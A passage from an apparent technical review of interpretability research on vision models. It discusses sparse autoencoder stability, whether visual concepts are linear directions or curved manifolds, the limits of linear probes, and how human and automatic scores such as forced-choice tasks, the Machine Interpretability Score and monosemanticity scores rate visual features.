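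Li's data also show that a shared subspace is of limited use for editing. If a feature seemed missing only because the second SAE had split it into several parts, a combination of the second SAE's features should be able to replace it. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions to the first feature's contribution. In any setting, at most 11 of the pairs without high cosines passed with this replacement, though layer 6 alone had 2,048 such pairs. Two SAEs may well span similar directions but activate them on different patches, which a weighted sum with fixed weights can't correct.

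Li also wanted to know whether features that pass the test get the same names in the other run, but could name too few features from the object annotations to tell.

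## What if a visual concept is not a single direction?

Two SAEs may also disagree because the vision model doesn't store a concept as a single direction. An SAE gives each feature one atom, which is a single direction. This suits a concept that varies only in strength, such as stripes, but not orientation, which returns to its starting value after a full turn.

### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

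The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model's concepts correspond to directions in its activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They use Lewis Smith's distinction between a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, and a weak form, in which some features are.

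One counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several, mostly from language models, some of which arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is very hard to refute, and finding that it holds for one feature in one model is little evidence that it holds for others. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature definition and data for every claim.

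How a concept is defined can greatly affect how accurately a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, predicts it from a model's representation. In one study of a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

### Reading, storing and changing a concept

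When people refer to a concept's "direction", they often conflate three claims that may not all be true of the same concept: that a linear probe can read the concept, that the model stores it along one direction, and that moving the representation in that direction changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose unit 1 equals size plus brightness, and unit 2 equals brightness. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads size perfectly, but changing only size moves the representation along (1, 0). If we add the probe's weights to the representation as though they were the size direction, size rises by 2 and brightness falls by 1. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product makes the directions for reading and editing a concept match when the concept is defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen", but their theory covers only the last layer of a language model.

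A concept that can be read from a model's representation may also have no effect on the model's predictions. Position in the dSprites classifier is a possible example, because a linear readout recovered it even though the task didn't require it.

### Orientation on a circle

Suppose a model stores the orientation θ of an object with no symmetry as the point (cos θ, sin θ). The first coordinate alone is 0.5 for both 60° and 300°.

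No other single coordinate can change continuously with orientation and still distinguish every orientation. Let f(θ) be any continuous coordinate, and let d(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°). After half a turn, d has the same size but the opposite sign, so it must be zero at some angle in between, where f has the same value for two opposite orientations. The angle in degrees gives each orientation its own value, but it jumps from 360 to 0 between two nearly identical images. Two coordinates are therefore the fewest that can distinguish every orientation continuously.

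Editing is also more complicated, because no fixed vector turns the object by 90° from every starting orientation. To turn it from 0° to 90°, we add (−1, 1) to (1, 0) and get (0, 1). If we add the same vector at 180°, which is (−1, 0), we get (−2, 1), which is not on the circle and doesn't correspond to any orientation.

A dictionary can represent this circle exactly with two atoms at right angles if their coefficients can be negative. A standard SAE doesn't allow negative coefficients, and its sparsity constraint favours spreading many atoms around the circle. If only one feature can be active for orientation, eight atoms spaced 45° apart each cover a 45° wedge, and the reconstruction loses 5.0% of the squared length on average. With 16 atoms, the loss falls to 1.3%. An L1 penalty also favours more atoms. With atoms only along the axes, an orientation of 45° needs two coefficients of 0.71,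 which add up to 1.41, while an atom at 45° needs a single coefficient of 1.

Training therefore favors adding more and more local atoms to the SAE, such as "facing left" and "facing slightly more left". *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), which trained SAEs on points of a circle, raises the concern that an SAE could use atoms this way, leaving fewer for rarer features.

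Local atoms also make the solution less unique. If all orientations are equally common, rotating all eight atoms by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so two runs could end up half a wedge apart. Their matched atoms would have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but each atom would share only half of its activating orientations with its match. This might explain some of the feature pairs in Li's experiments that had similar atoms but different effects, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

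*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about unstable dictionaries in general. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle, in activation space. In the paper's terms, an SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of atoms reconstructs every point on it, and tiles the manifold if different atoms cover different parts.

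In synthetic data with 512 atoms, the SAE captured the manifolds best with about four active features. With fewer, it split them among unrelated atoms. With more, many redundant atoms were active at each point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They could still recover the groups afterwards by looking at which atoms tended to be active together or to exclude each other. Their evidence from trained models comes from language models.

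### Blocks of atoms in vision models

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single atoms with blocks of several atoms. The method keeps the few blocks with the longest codes and sets the rest to zero. Within an active block, each coordinate can be positive or negative. The length of the block's code shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept is present, such as a particular orientation.

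They tested this on InceptionV1, an early image classifier with units that detect curves. Each of these units responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each of the SAE features that Liv Gorton found in the same model. But a single block of 16 dimensions responded to all orientations.

As a synthetic curve turned through 360°, the block's output traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into simpler ones that wind once, twice and three times per turn and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. Each simpler loop needs two dimensions, so the model uses about six to represent a quantity that needs only two. The loop that winds twice returns to the same point after half a turn, which may explain why some curve units respond to opposite orientations. This is good evidence of a circular feature in a vision model, although it concerns the orientation of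 curves rather than of whole objects.

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. Blocks also described the representations in fewer bits than single atoms did. Part of this saving comes from needing fewer labels, because specifying 10 of 1,000 blocks takes 78 bits, while specifying 30 of 3,000 separate atoms takes 239. These results show that directions are often active in groups, but each group isn't necessarily one concept, since a block could also hold several ordinary features that tend to occur together.

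The method selects blocks by length, which doesn't change when the coordinates inside a block are rotated. Those coordinates are therefore no better determined than the units that mixed size and stripes. Fel and colleagues use principal component analysis to choose coordinates for each block.

### The Minkowski account of DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that visual concepts are regions rather than directions. They began with an archetypal SAE for DINOv2, with 32,000 atoms, of which 8 were active per patch. Several of their measurements don't fit the picture of rare features at nearly right angles:

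- Three features were active throughout the data set and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.
- Some atoms were almost exact opposites, such as those for white and black shirts.
- Atoms overlapped more than random vectors do.
- The patches of a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the removal of information about position.

Some of the overlap may come from the method, since archetypal SAEs had high coherence in earlier tests.

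The proposed explanation is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It assumes a large set of landmark vectors, called archetypes, divided into groups. A patch vector is then a sum over a few active groups,

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i,

where aᵢⱼ is archetype j of group i. Each group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, so its contribution always stays within a bounded region. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. The set of all sums that take one point from each region is called their Minkowski sum.

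Fel and colleagues point out that transformers contain this kind of structure. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But the network computes new vectors for each image, so it doesn't follow that all images share a fixed set of archetypes.

The direct evidence is also limited. Straight lines between two patch vectors quickly left the region where the data lie, while paths through neighbouring patch vectors stayed close to it. Such paths would stay close for many kinds of data, because they run from one data point to the next. In another test, 10 archetypes per image reconstructed patches better than the SAE did. This suggests that a single image has a simple structure, but is weaker evidence of structure common to all images. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say other mechanisms could produce it.

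Even if the hypothesis is true, the regions may not be identifiable. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. The same set of vectors could therefore come from two concepts with three archetypes each or from three concepts with two each. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between them. Their proof uses only the set of possible vectors. How often each vector occurs might rule out some decompositions, much as the distribution of the data fixes the rotation in linear ICA.

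### The linear centroids hypothesis

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep the idea of directions but look for them in a different space. They object that a direction in the activations may have no influence on the rest of the network. For any part of the network, they take the Jacobian J, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and compute

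μ = Jᵀ1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. Each entry of μ, the centroid, is the total effect of one input on all the outputs. The hypothesis is that features are linear directions among these centroids.

Walker and colleagues tested this by colouring small images of clothing and varying how closely the colour related to the label. A linear probe could recover the colour from the activations even when it was irrelevant to the task, but could recover it from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant. Features from SAEs trained on DINOv2 centroids also classified new images more accurately than features from SAEs trained on ordinary activations.

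The colour experiment shows that centroids can help separate information a network uses from information it merely contains, but it doesn't establish that features in general are directions in centroid space. Centroids can miss effects because they add up all outputs. If an input raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, its entry in the centroid is zero. Walker and colleagues also report that SAEs trained on centroids learn more similar atoms for DINOv2 and DINOv3, but this is hard to interpret because the units of the two models need not correspond.

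### What a successful probe shows

Linear probes are the most common evidence that a model represents a concept linearly. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this test is too easy to pass. A network with random weights computes many non-linear functions of an image, and some weighted sum of enough such functions will approximate almost any smooth factor.

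They therefore also run the regression in reverse, predicting the representation from the factors. The reverse R² is the share of the representation's variance that the factors explain. If a representation has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance and one of them equals size, a probe recovers size perfectly, but the reverse R² is 0.01.

In a simulation with two factors, a random network with about 100 units already had an ordinary R² close to 1, but its reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2. Networks trained to output the factors had a reverse R² of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, although the factors could be read out perfectly in both cases.

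For the main test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals in two visual styles, and probed DINOv3 for their 12 position coordinates. The first two rows of the table use the model's whole-image vector, and the last two use the average of its patch vectors.

| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
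| Correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, probe moved to the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

With a better-tuned probe, the R² for random weights rises to 0.66, so much of the probe's success doesn't depend on training. The reverse scores separate the two networks much more clearly. Twelve factors can't explain more variance than the 12 largest principal components. In one style, the trained model reached 35% of this limit, compared with 5% for random weights. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36%, and random networks reached 7–11%.

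Training therefore adds structure, but the factors a probe can decode are only a modest part of it. This isn't evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't require a feature to have much variance. A rare feature with its own direction would also get a low reverse score.

A curved feature can get a low score too. If a model stores orientation as a perfect circle and we describe the orientation by an angle θ from −180° to 180°, the probe's R² is 0.61 and the reverse R² is 0.30. Both are 1 if we use cos θ and sin θ instead. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. In two of their six comparisons on standard benchmarks, whether the trained or the random network scored higher depended on how they encoded the factors.

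### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when we allow non-linear maps from activations to concepts, which seems natural if some concepts are curved. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. One of its tasks is to decide whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. An algorithm for this task might first store the answer to x₁ = x₂ as a variable.

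To look for this variable, researchers train an invertible map φ that transforms the network's hidden state so that one part should contain the variable. They replace that part with its value for another input, undo the map and run the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists for every algorithm that solves the task. The proof has five premises:

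- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly weak. Since the hidden state determines the input, φ can act as a huge lookup table. It can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the replacement, it can return a hidden state that leads to the right output, so the algorithm is in φ rather than in the network.

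The theorem only proves that such maps exist, so the experiments tested whether they can be learned. On the comparison task, linear maps did worse in the third layer of a small trained network, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random. In language models with random weights, they reached 100% accuracy at choosing which of two people a sentence refers to, although the models themselves couldn't do this task. None of these experiments used vision models, but the theorem isn't specific to language.

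Linear maps may miss concepts that a model stores, while unrestricted maps can find almost anything. A similar lack of restrictions leads to the impossibility result for non-linear ICA. Editing the network doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the tests already involve edits.

Identifiability conditions are one way to restrict the map before seeing how well it fits. For example, if a classifier meets the conditions of the theorem on image labels, its last layer is linear in the factors, so a linear map is enough to recover them. For block-sparse codes, one could allow the blocks to change order and the coordinates to rotate within each block. Orientation could then occupy a circle without mixing with size. But the restriction is justified only if the conditions hold. A classifier with too few units can have a non-linear optimum, in which case a linear map would miss information in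 its representation.

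## How do people score the interpretability of visual features?

A feature can appear in every training run without making sense to people, so researchers have to test interpretability separately. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that many ordinary categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, which makes "interpretable" hard to define. The paper therefore measures a unit's interpretability by how well people do on a task that requires understanding the unit.

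### A forced-choice trial

The usual task is the two-alternative forced choice, which Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2021. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant also sees two new images, called queries, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and has to pick the one that activates it more. For example, if all the strong references contain stripes and the weak ones don't, the participant should pick a zebra over a plain grey horse.

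The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50% on average. If participants know the answer in some trials and guess in the rest, a score of 80% means they knew it in 60% of trials. Scores for single units are noisy. With 30 answers, pure guessing gives 20 or more correct about 5% of the time.

The choice of queries determines how hard a trial is. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) created 20 easy trials per unit by ranking ImageNet's training images by how strongly they activate the unit. They used the top 180 images as references and the next 20 as queries, and chose the weak images the same way from the bottom of the ranking. All the strong images therefore come from the top 0.02% of about 1.28 million. For harder trials, they kept the references but took the strong queries from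 the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile.

They ran the harder trials on two models. Accuracy already fell sharply with query images at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Units that scored high in the easy trials did not reliably do so in the harder ones. A high score on easy trials therefore shows that people can recognise what makes a unit respond most or least strongly, but they may be unable to predict its response to more ordinary images.

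### What a correct answer doesn't prove

A participant can pick the right query image while misunderstanding what the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit for feathers, whose top images would probably show birds. Someone who thinks the unit responds to beaks would still pick the right query. Polysemantic units can also score well. If the strong references show donuts and carrots, a participant can match a carrot to the carrots without finding anything donuts and carrots have in common.

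Participants can even answer correctly while ignoring the strong references. If several weak references show corn, the query with corn is probably the wrong one, whatever the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

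These unequal baselines complicate comparisons between models. With the proper references, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. It closed 57.5% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, and ViT-B/32 closed 56.9%, which is practically a tie.

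### The 2023 study of scale

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the forced-choice task to test whether units become easier to interpret as models and data sets grow. Their nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million image–caption pairs. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks. They published the data set as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability.

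With natural images as references, the models scored around 80% and most differences between them were not significant. Neither larger models nor larger data sets improved scores, and the newest architectures did worse than the almost ten-year-old GoogLeNet. The study was designed to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Synthetic references, which an algorithm optimises to activate the unit, were less helpful than natural images for every model tested with both.

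Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties of a unit's activations that would predict its score. Units whose activity was concentrated in one part of the image were not reliably easier to interpret; the correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across models. Sparse activation made no meaningful difference either, whether they measured sparsity by counting inactive positions within images or images on which the whole unit was inactive. These were the networks' own units, however, so we can't infer from this result whether the features of a sparse dictionary are easier to interpret.

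### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000. To test entire networks, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim compares the images' representations in several vision models fine-tuned on human similarity judgments.

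The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the estimated probability of picking the right query, averaged over N = 20 trials. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strong and weak references, and q⁺ and q⁻ the strong and weak queries. For either query q, let Δ(q) be its average similarity to the images in E⁺ minus its average similarity to those in E⁻. Then

p = σ(α·(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))) and MIS = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and α controls how confident the choice is.

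Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.30 and 0.40. Then Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. The paper gives α as 0.16, fitted to the human scores of 5% of the units. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so p could not exceed 0.65 with this α, but the paper reports scores up to 0.99. The calculation presumably divides by 0.16 instead, which gives p = 0.94 in the example.

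Zimmermann and colleagues validated MIS against the human scores from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human answers limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82, so there is almost no room for improvement on this data set. Older similarity models did nearly as well on model averages but reached only 0.50 and 0.70 on single units.

They also tested MIS's predictions on new units. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people do the forced-choice task. As predicted, people did best on the high-MIS units and worst on the low-MIS units, with randomly chosen units in between.

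Like the human task, MIS has the main weakness that elimination works. Suppose the strong references have nothing in common, and both queries have a similarity of 0.30 to them. If q⁻ has a similarity of 0.60 to the weak references and q⁺ has 0.25, p is still 0.90. The match with human scores shows that MIS predicts how well people do on the task, but it doesn't show whether they did well by understanding the unit.

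MIS also compares images only in pairs, whereas people can look at all the references and see what they have in common. Klindt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "apple", which belongs with "orange" if the context is fruit but with "android" if it is operating systems. Like the clarity score used for Sparse CLIP, MIS may therefore be too low for units that respond to a shared texture.

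### Results from 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues computed MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that human testing on this scale would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score of a model's units ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored around 0.95 in all models, so the averages differed mainly because some models had more units close to chance.

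More accurate ImageNet classifiers had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. Accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation between models, but the trend is clearer than nine models could have shown. While a ResNet-50 was training, its average MIS rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then similarly declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

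Wider layers also scored higher, at least among convolutional and linear layers. This would make sense if extra units reduce superposition, although width may be related to other properties, such as a layer's depth.

### Where is the feature, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. *Localizability* is how well people can predict where a feature is active in a new image, and *semanticity* is how well they can describe it. They tested SAE features instead of units. For each of six vision transformers, they trained a TopK SAE on the patch vectors of the final representation. Each SAE had ten times as many features as there were units, with 38 features active at a time.

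Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, a heatmap for each image showing where the feature is active, and a synthetic image. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

In the localizability task, participants clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to be. Let p be the share of pixels with heatmap values up to that of the clicked pixel, and p_μ the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

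s = 0.5·p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.75 − 0.5·p_μ, where p_μ is the fraction of pixels below the mean. This equals 0.5 only when half the pixels are below the mean. For a concentrated feature with 80% of pixels below the mean, random clicks average 0.35, so the scale puts such features at a slight disadvantage. People also don't click at random, and someone who always clicks on the main object may score well without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues report no control for this.

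In the semanticity task, participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's *plausibility* is its average similarity, measured with a CLIP model, to crops around the feature's peak in the nine images. Plausibility averaged 0.19 for descriptions paired with images of other features, and the highest scores were about 0.35. *Agreement* is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model.

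### Scores for six vision transformers

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models. The other four are foundation models about the size of ViT-B, trained for general use without class labels. The table shows localizability as a percentage.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
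|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility were small, but they didn't depend on using CLIP to measure plausibility. With each of six other image–text models, a supervised model scored highest and SigLIP lowest. Confidence didn't reliably predict the other scores. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest localizability and agreement.

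The size of the localizability gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. DINOv3 and CLIP also moved ahead of ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind, so the evidence that they are harder to interpret is stronger than the evidence that foundation models in general are.

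### What predicts the scores?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on image classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) or grouping patches by object. They conclude that the gap is not a trade-off with capability. Six models are too few to support this conclusion, because a correlation across six models has to be stronger than about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. All the correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and the MIS study found −0.54 across 835 models. A moderate trade-off would fit both sets of results.

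The best predictor was locality, the extent to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer score,

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1),

where x contains the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the length of x. H is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 for a single active pixel. A heatmap that is uniform over a quarter of the image and zero elsewhere scores about 0.5. Average locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was 8.6 points above DINOv2 on localizability.

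This seems to contradict the 2023 study, which found no benefit from concentrated activity. But that study compared single units within a model, while these correlations compare the averages of six models. Participants in the forced-choice task also never have to identify where a unit is active. The new study uses the same kind of heatmap to define locality, show participants what to look for and determine which clicks are right, so some of the correlation with localizability may come from the method itself.

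The other predictor was agreement with people about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. On THINGS, a data set of human similarity judgments, this agreement correlated with all three interpretability scores at about 0.85. On a second data set, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, didn't predict interpretability, and neither did attending to the same image regions as people.

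Including the supplementary analyses, Colin and colleagues compared eleven properties of the six models with three interpretability scores, so a few of the 33 correlations could be significant by chance. They acknowledge that six models are too few to separate properties that tend to occur together, such as locality and broad similarity. Training otherwise identical models with and without a locality objective would be a better test.

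### How the choice of features and images affects the comparison

The three studies sampled different kinds of features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel picked units at random from many layers, and the MIS study used nearly all units. Colin and colleagues took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and selected the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction for that image. They excluded features active on more than 10% of patches. All models were compared on the same images, but the scores cover only features that are useful for ImageNet classification. This favored the supervised models, because their training had already shaped their features for this kind of task.

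The 1,677 selections for each model covered 1,305 different features for ViT-B but only 545 for CLIP, because the same CLIP features were important for many images. The MIS results suggest that models differ mainly in their least interpretable units. If so, selecting important features could hide much of the difference between models or exaggerate it, depending on how often those units affect predictions.

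All three studies explain a feature through its top images, so participants never see what moderate activation looks like. Synthetic images also depend on the method used to generate them. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images generated for 100 SAE features, without knowing which method had made each set. They rated images from EnergyDPS, a newer method, as clearer than those from MACO, which Colin and colleagues used. A low score can therefore reflect a poor explanation as well as an obscure feature, although participants in Colin and colleagues' study also saw natural images and heatmaps.

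The scores may also depend on which features an SAE finds, so Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model from a different seed. They counted a feature as matched if its cosine similarity to any feature in the second SAE was above 0.5, a fairly lenient threshold.

| Model | Reconstruction (R²) | Matched features | Localizability, all features | Localizability, matched only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
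| ViT-S | 0.715 | 64.6% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 0.715 | 80.4% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 0.802 | 83.7% | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 0.821 | 50.7% | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 0.726 | 50.1% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 0.896 | 76.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 |

The foundation models' SAEs reconstructed representations better than the supervised models' SAEs did, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the foundation models' low scores. Restricting the comparison to matched features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead. However, all the SAEs were of the same type and had the same number of active features, which may suit some models better than others.

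In the MIS study, the original units in one layer of a ResNet-50 averaged 0.854, while SAEs with ten times as many features reached up to 0.922. That gain is more than half the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 835 models. In a layer of GoogLeNet whose units already averaged 0.912, SAEs made little difference. An SAE may therefore narrow the gap between two models simply because one of them had less room to improve.

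## Can automatic scores replace human judgment?

MIS is modeled on one human task, in which people can find the right answer by elimination. Other automatic scores do without the task and measure how alike a feature's images are, how well a written description predicts the feature's activity, how closely that activity follows existing labels, or whether the feature responds when one thing in a picture changes. All of them can be run on large numbers of SAE features, but they often rank features or SAEs differently.

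### Similarity between a feature's images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the monosemanticity score. It assumes that a feature for a single concept is active on images that look alike. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m. The feature's activations are put on a scale from 0 for the weakest image to 1 for the strongest. With these rescaled activations written as aₙ, the score is the average similarity of all pairs of different images, weighted by the product of their activations:

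MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

For example, three photographs might show a red parrot, a green parrot and a ruler, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so the score is (0.64 + 0.02 + 0.016)/1.16 = 0.58. If the ruler had an activation of 1, the score would fall to 0.32. Images with an activation of 0 do not affect the score.

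The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature fully active on 1% of images and inactive on the rest could score at most about 0.0001. Since the paper describes a weighted average and reports scores up to 1.00, its results presumably come from the version above. The difference matters for a later study that used the printed formula.

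To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. They asked 1,000 such questions and collected three answers to each. The majority chose the feature with the higher score in 79.0% of the questions. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

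The questions covered score differences up to 0.9 about evenly, so average agreement was higher than it would be for typical pairs of features. In one of the SAEs, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features picked at random would differ by roughly 0.2, and agreement at that difference was about 66–71%. People also judged only similarity, so the study doesn't show that they could name the features or predict when they are active.

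### SAE features and CLIP's own units

Pach and colleagues then scored SAEs for a large CLIP model, using DINOv2 as the separate encoder. The table shows results for the last layer with a Matryoshka SAE, a variant in which smaller groups of features must also reconstruct the representation on their own. About 20 of its features are active per image.

| Features per CLIP unit | Mean score | Best score |
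|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own units, no SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The best score rises with width partly because there are more features to choose from, 49,152 in the last row. A feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The mean score is highest at a moderate width. Stricter sparsity also raises the mean but worsens reconstruction. Reducing the number of active features per image from 50 to one raised the mean from 0.07 to 0.37 and lowered R² from 75% to 31%.

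In Pach and colleagues' tests, the SAE scores higher than CLIP's own units even when it has no more features than CLIP has units, and they conclude that sparse reconstruction itself separates concepts. But every CLIP unit scored 0.01, which suggests that the score can't distinguish such units, probably because they are active to some degree on nearly all images.

For example, suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten photographs of parrots and 0.5 on 990 other images. Each pair of parrot photographs has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.01. The unit scores 0.01 because almost half a million other pairs outweigh the 45 parrot pairs. Changing the 0.5 activations to 0 raises the score to 0.90, although the top ten images stay the same. Much of the gap between CLIP's units and SAE features may therefore come from the SAE's zeros, and a person who looked only at top images might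 see a smaller difference.

### The choice of image encoder

The scale of the scores depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. With DINOv2, the mean rises from 0.0135 for CLIP's units to 0.23 for the SAE with four features per unit, a seventeenfold increase. With a smaller CLIP model as the encoder, it rises from 0.48 to 0.62, or by 29%. These scores are hard to interpret without each encoder's baseline, which is the score of a unit that is active on every image. That baseline is roughly the average similarity of random images, which is close to zero for DINOv2 and about 0.48 for the smaller CLIP model.

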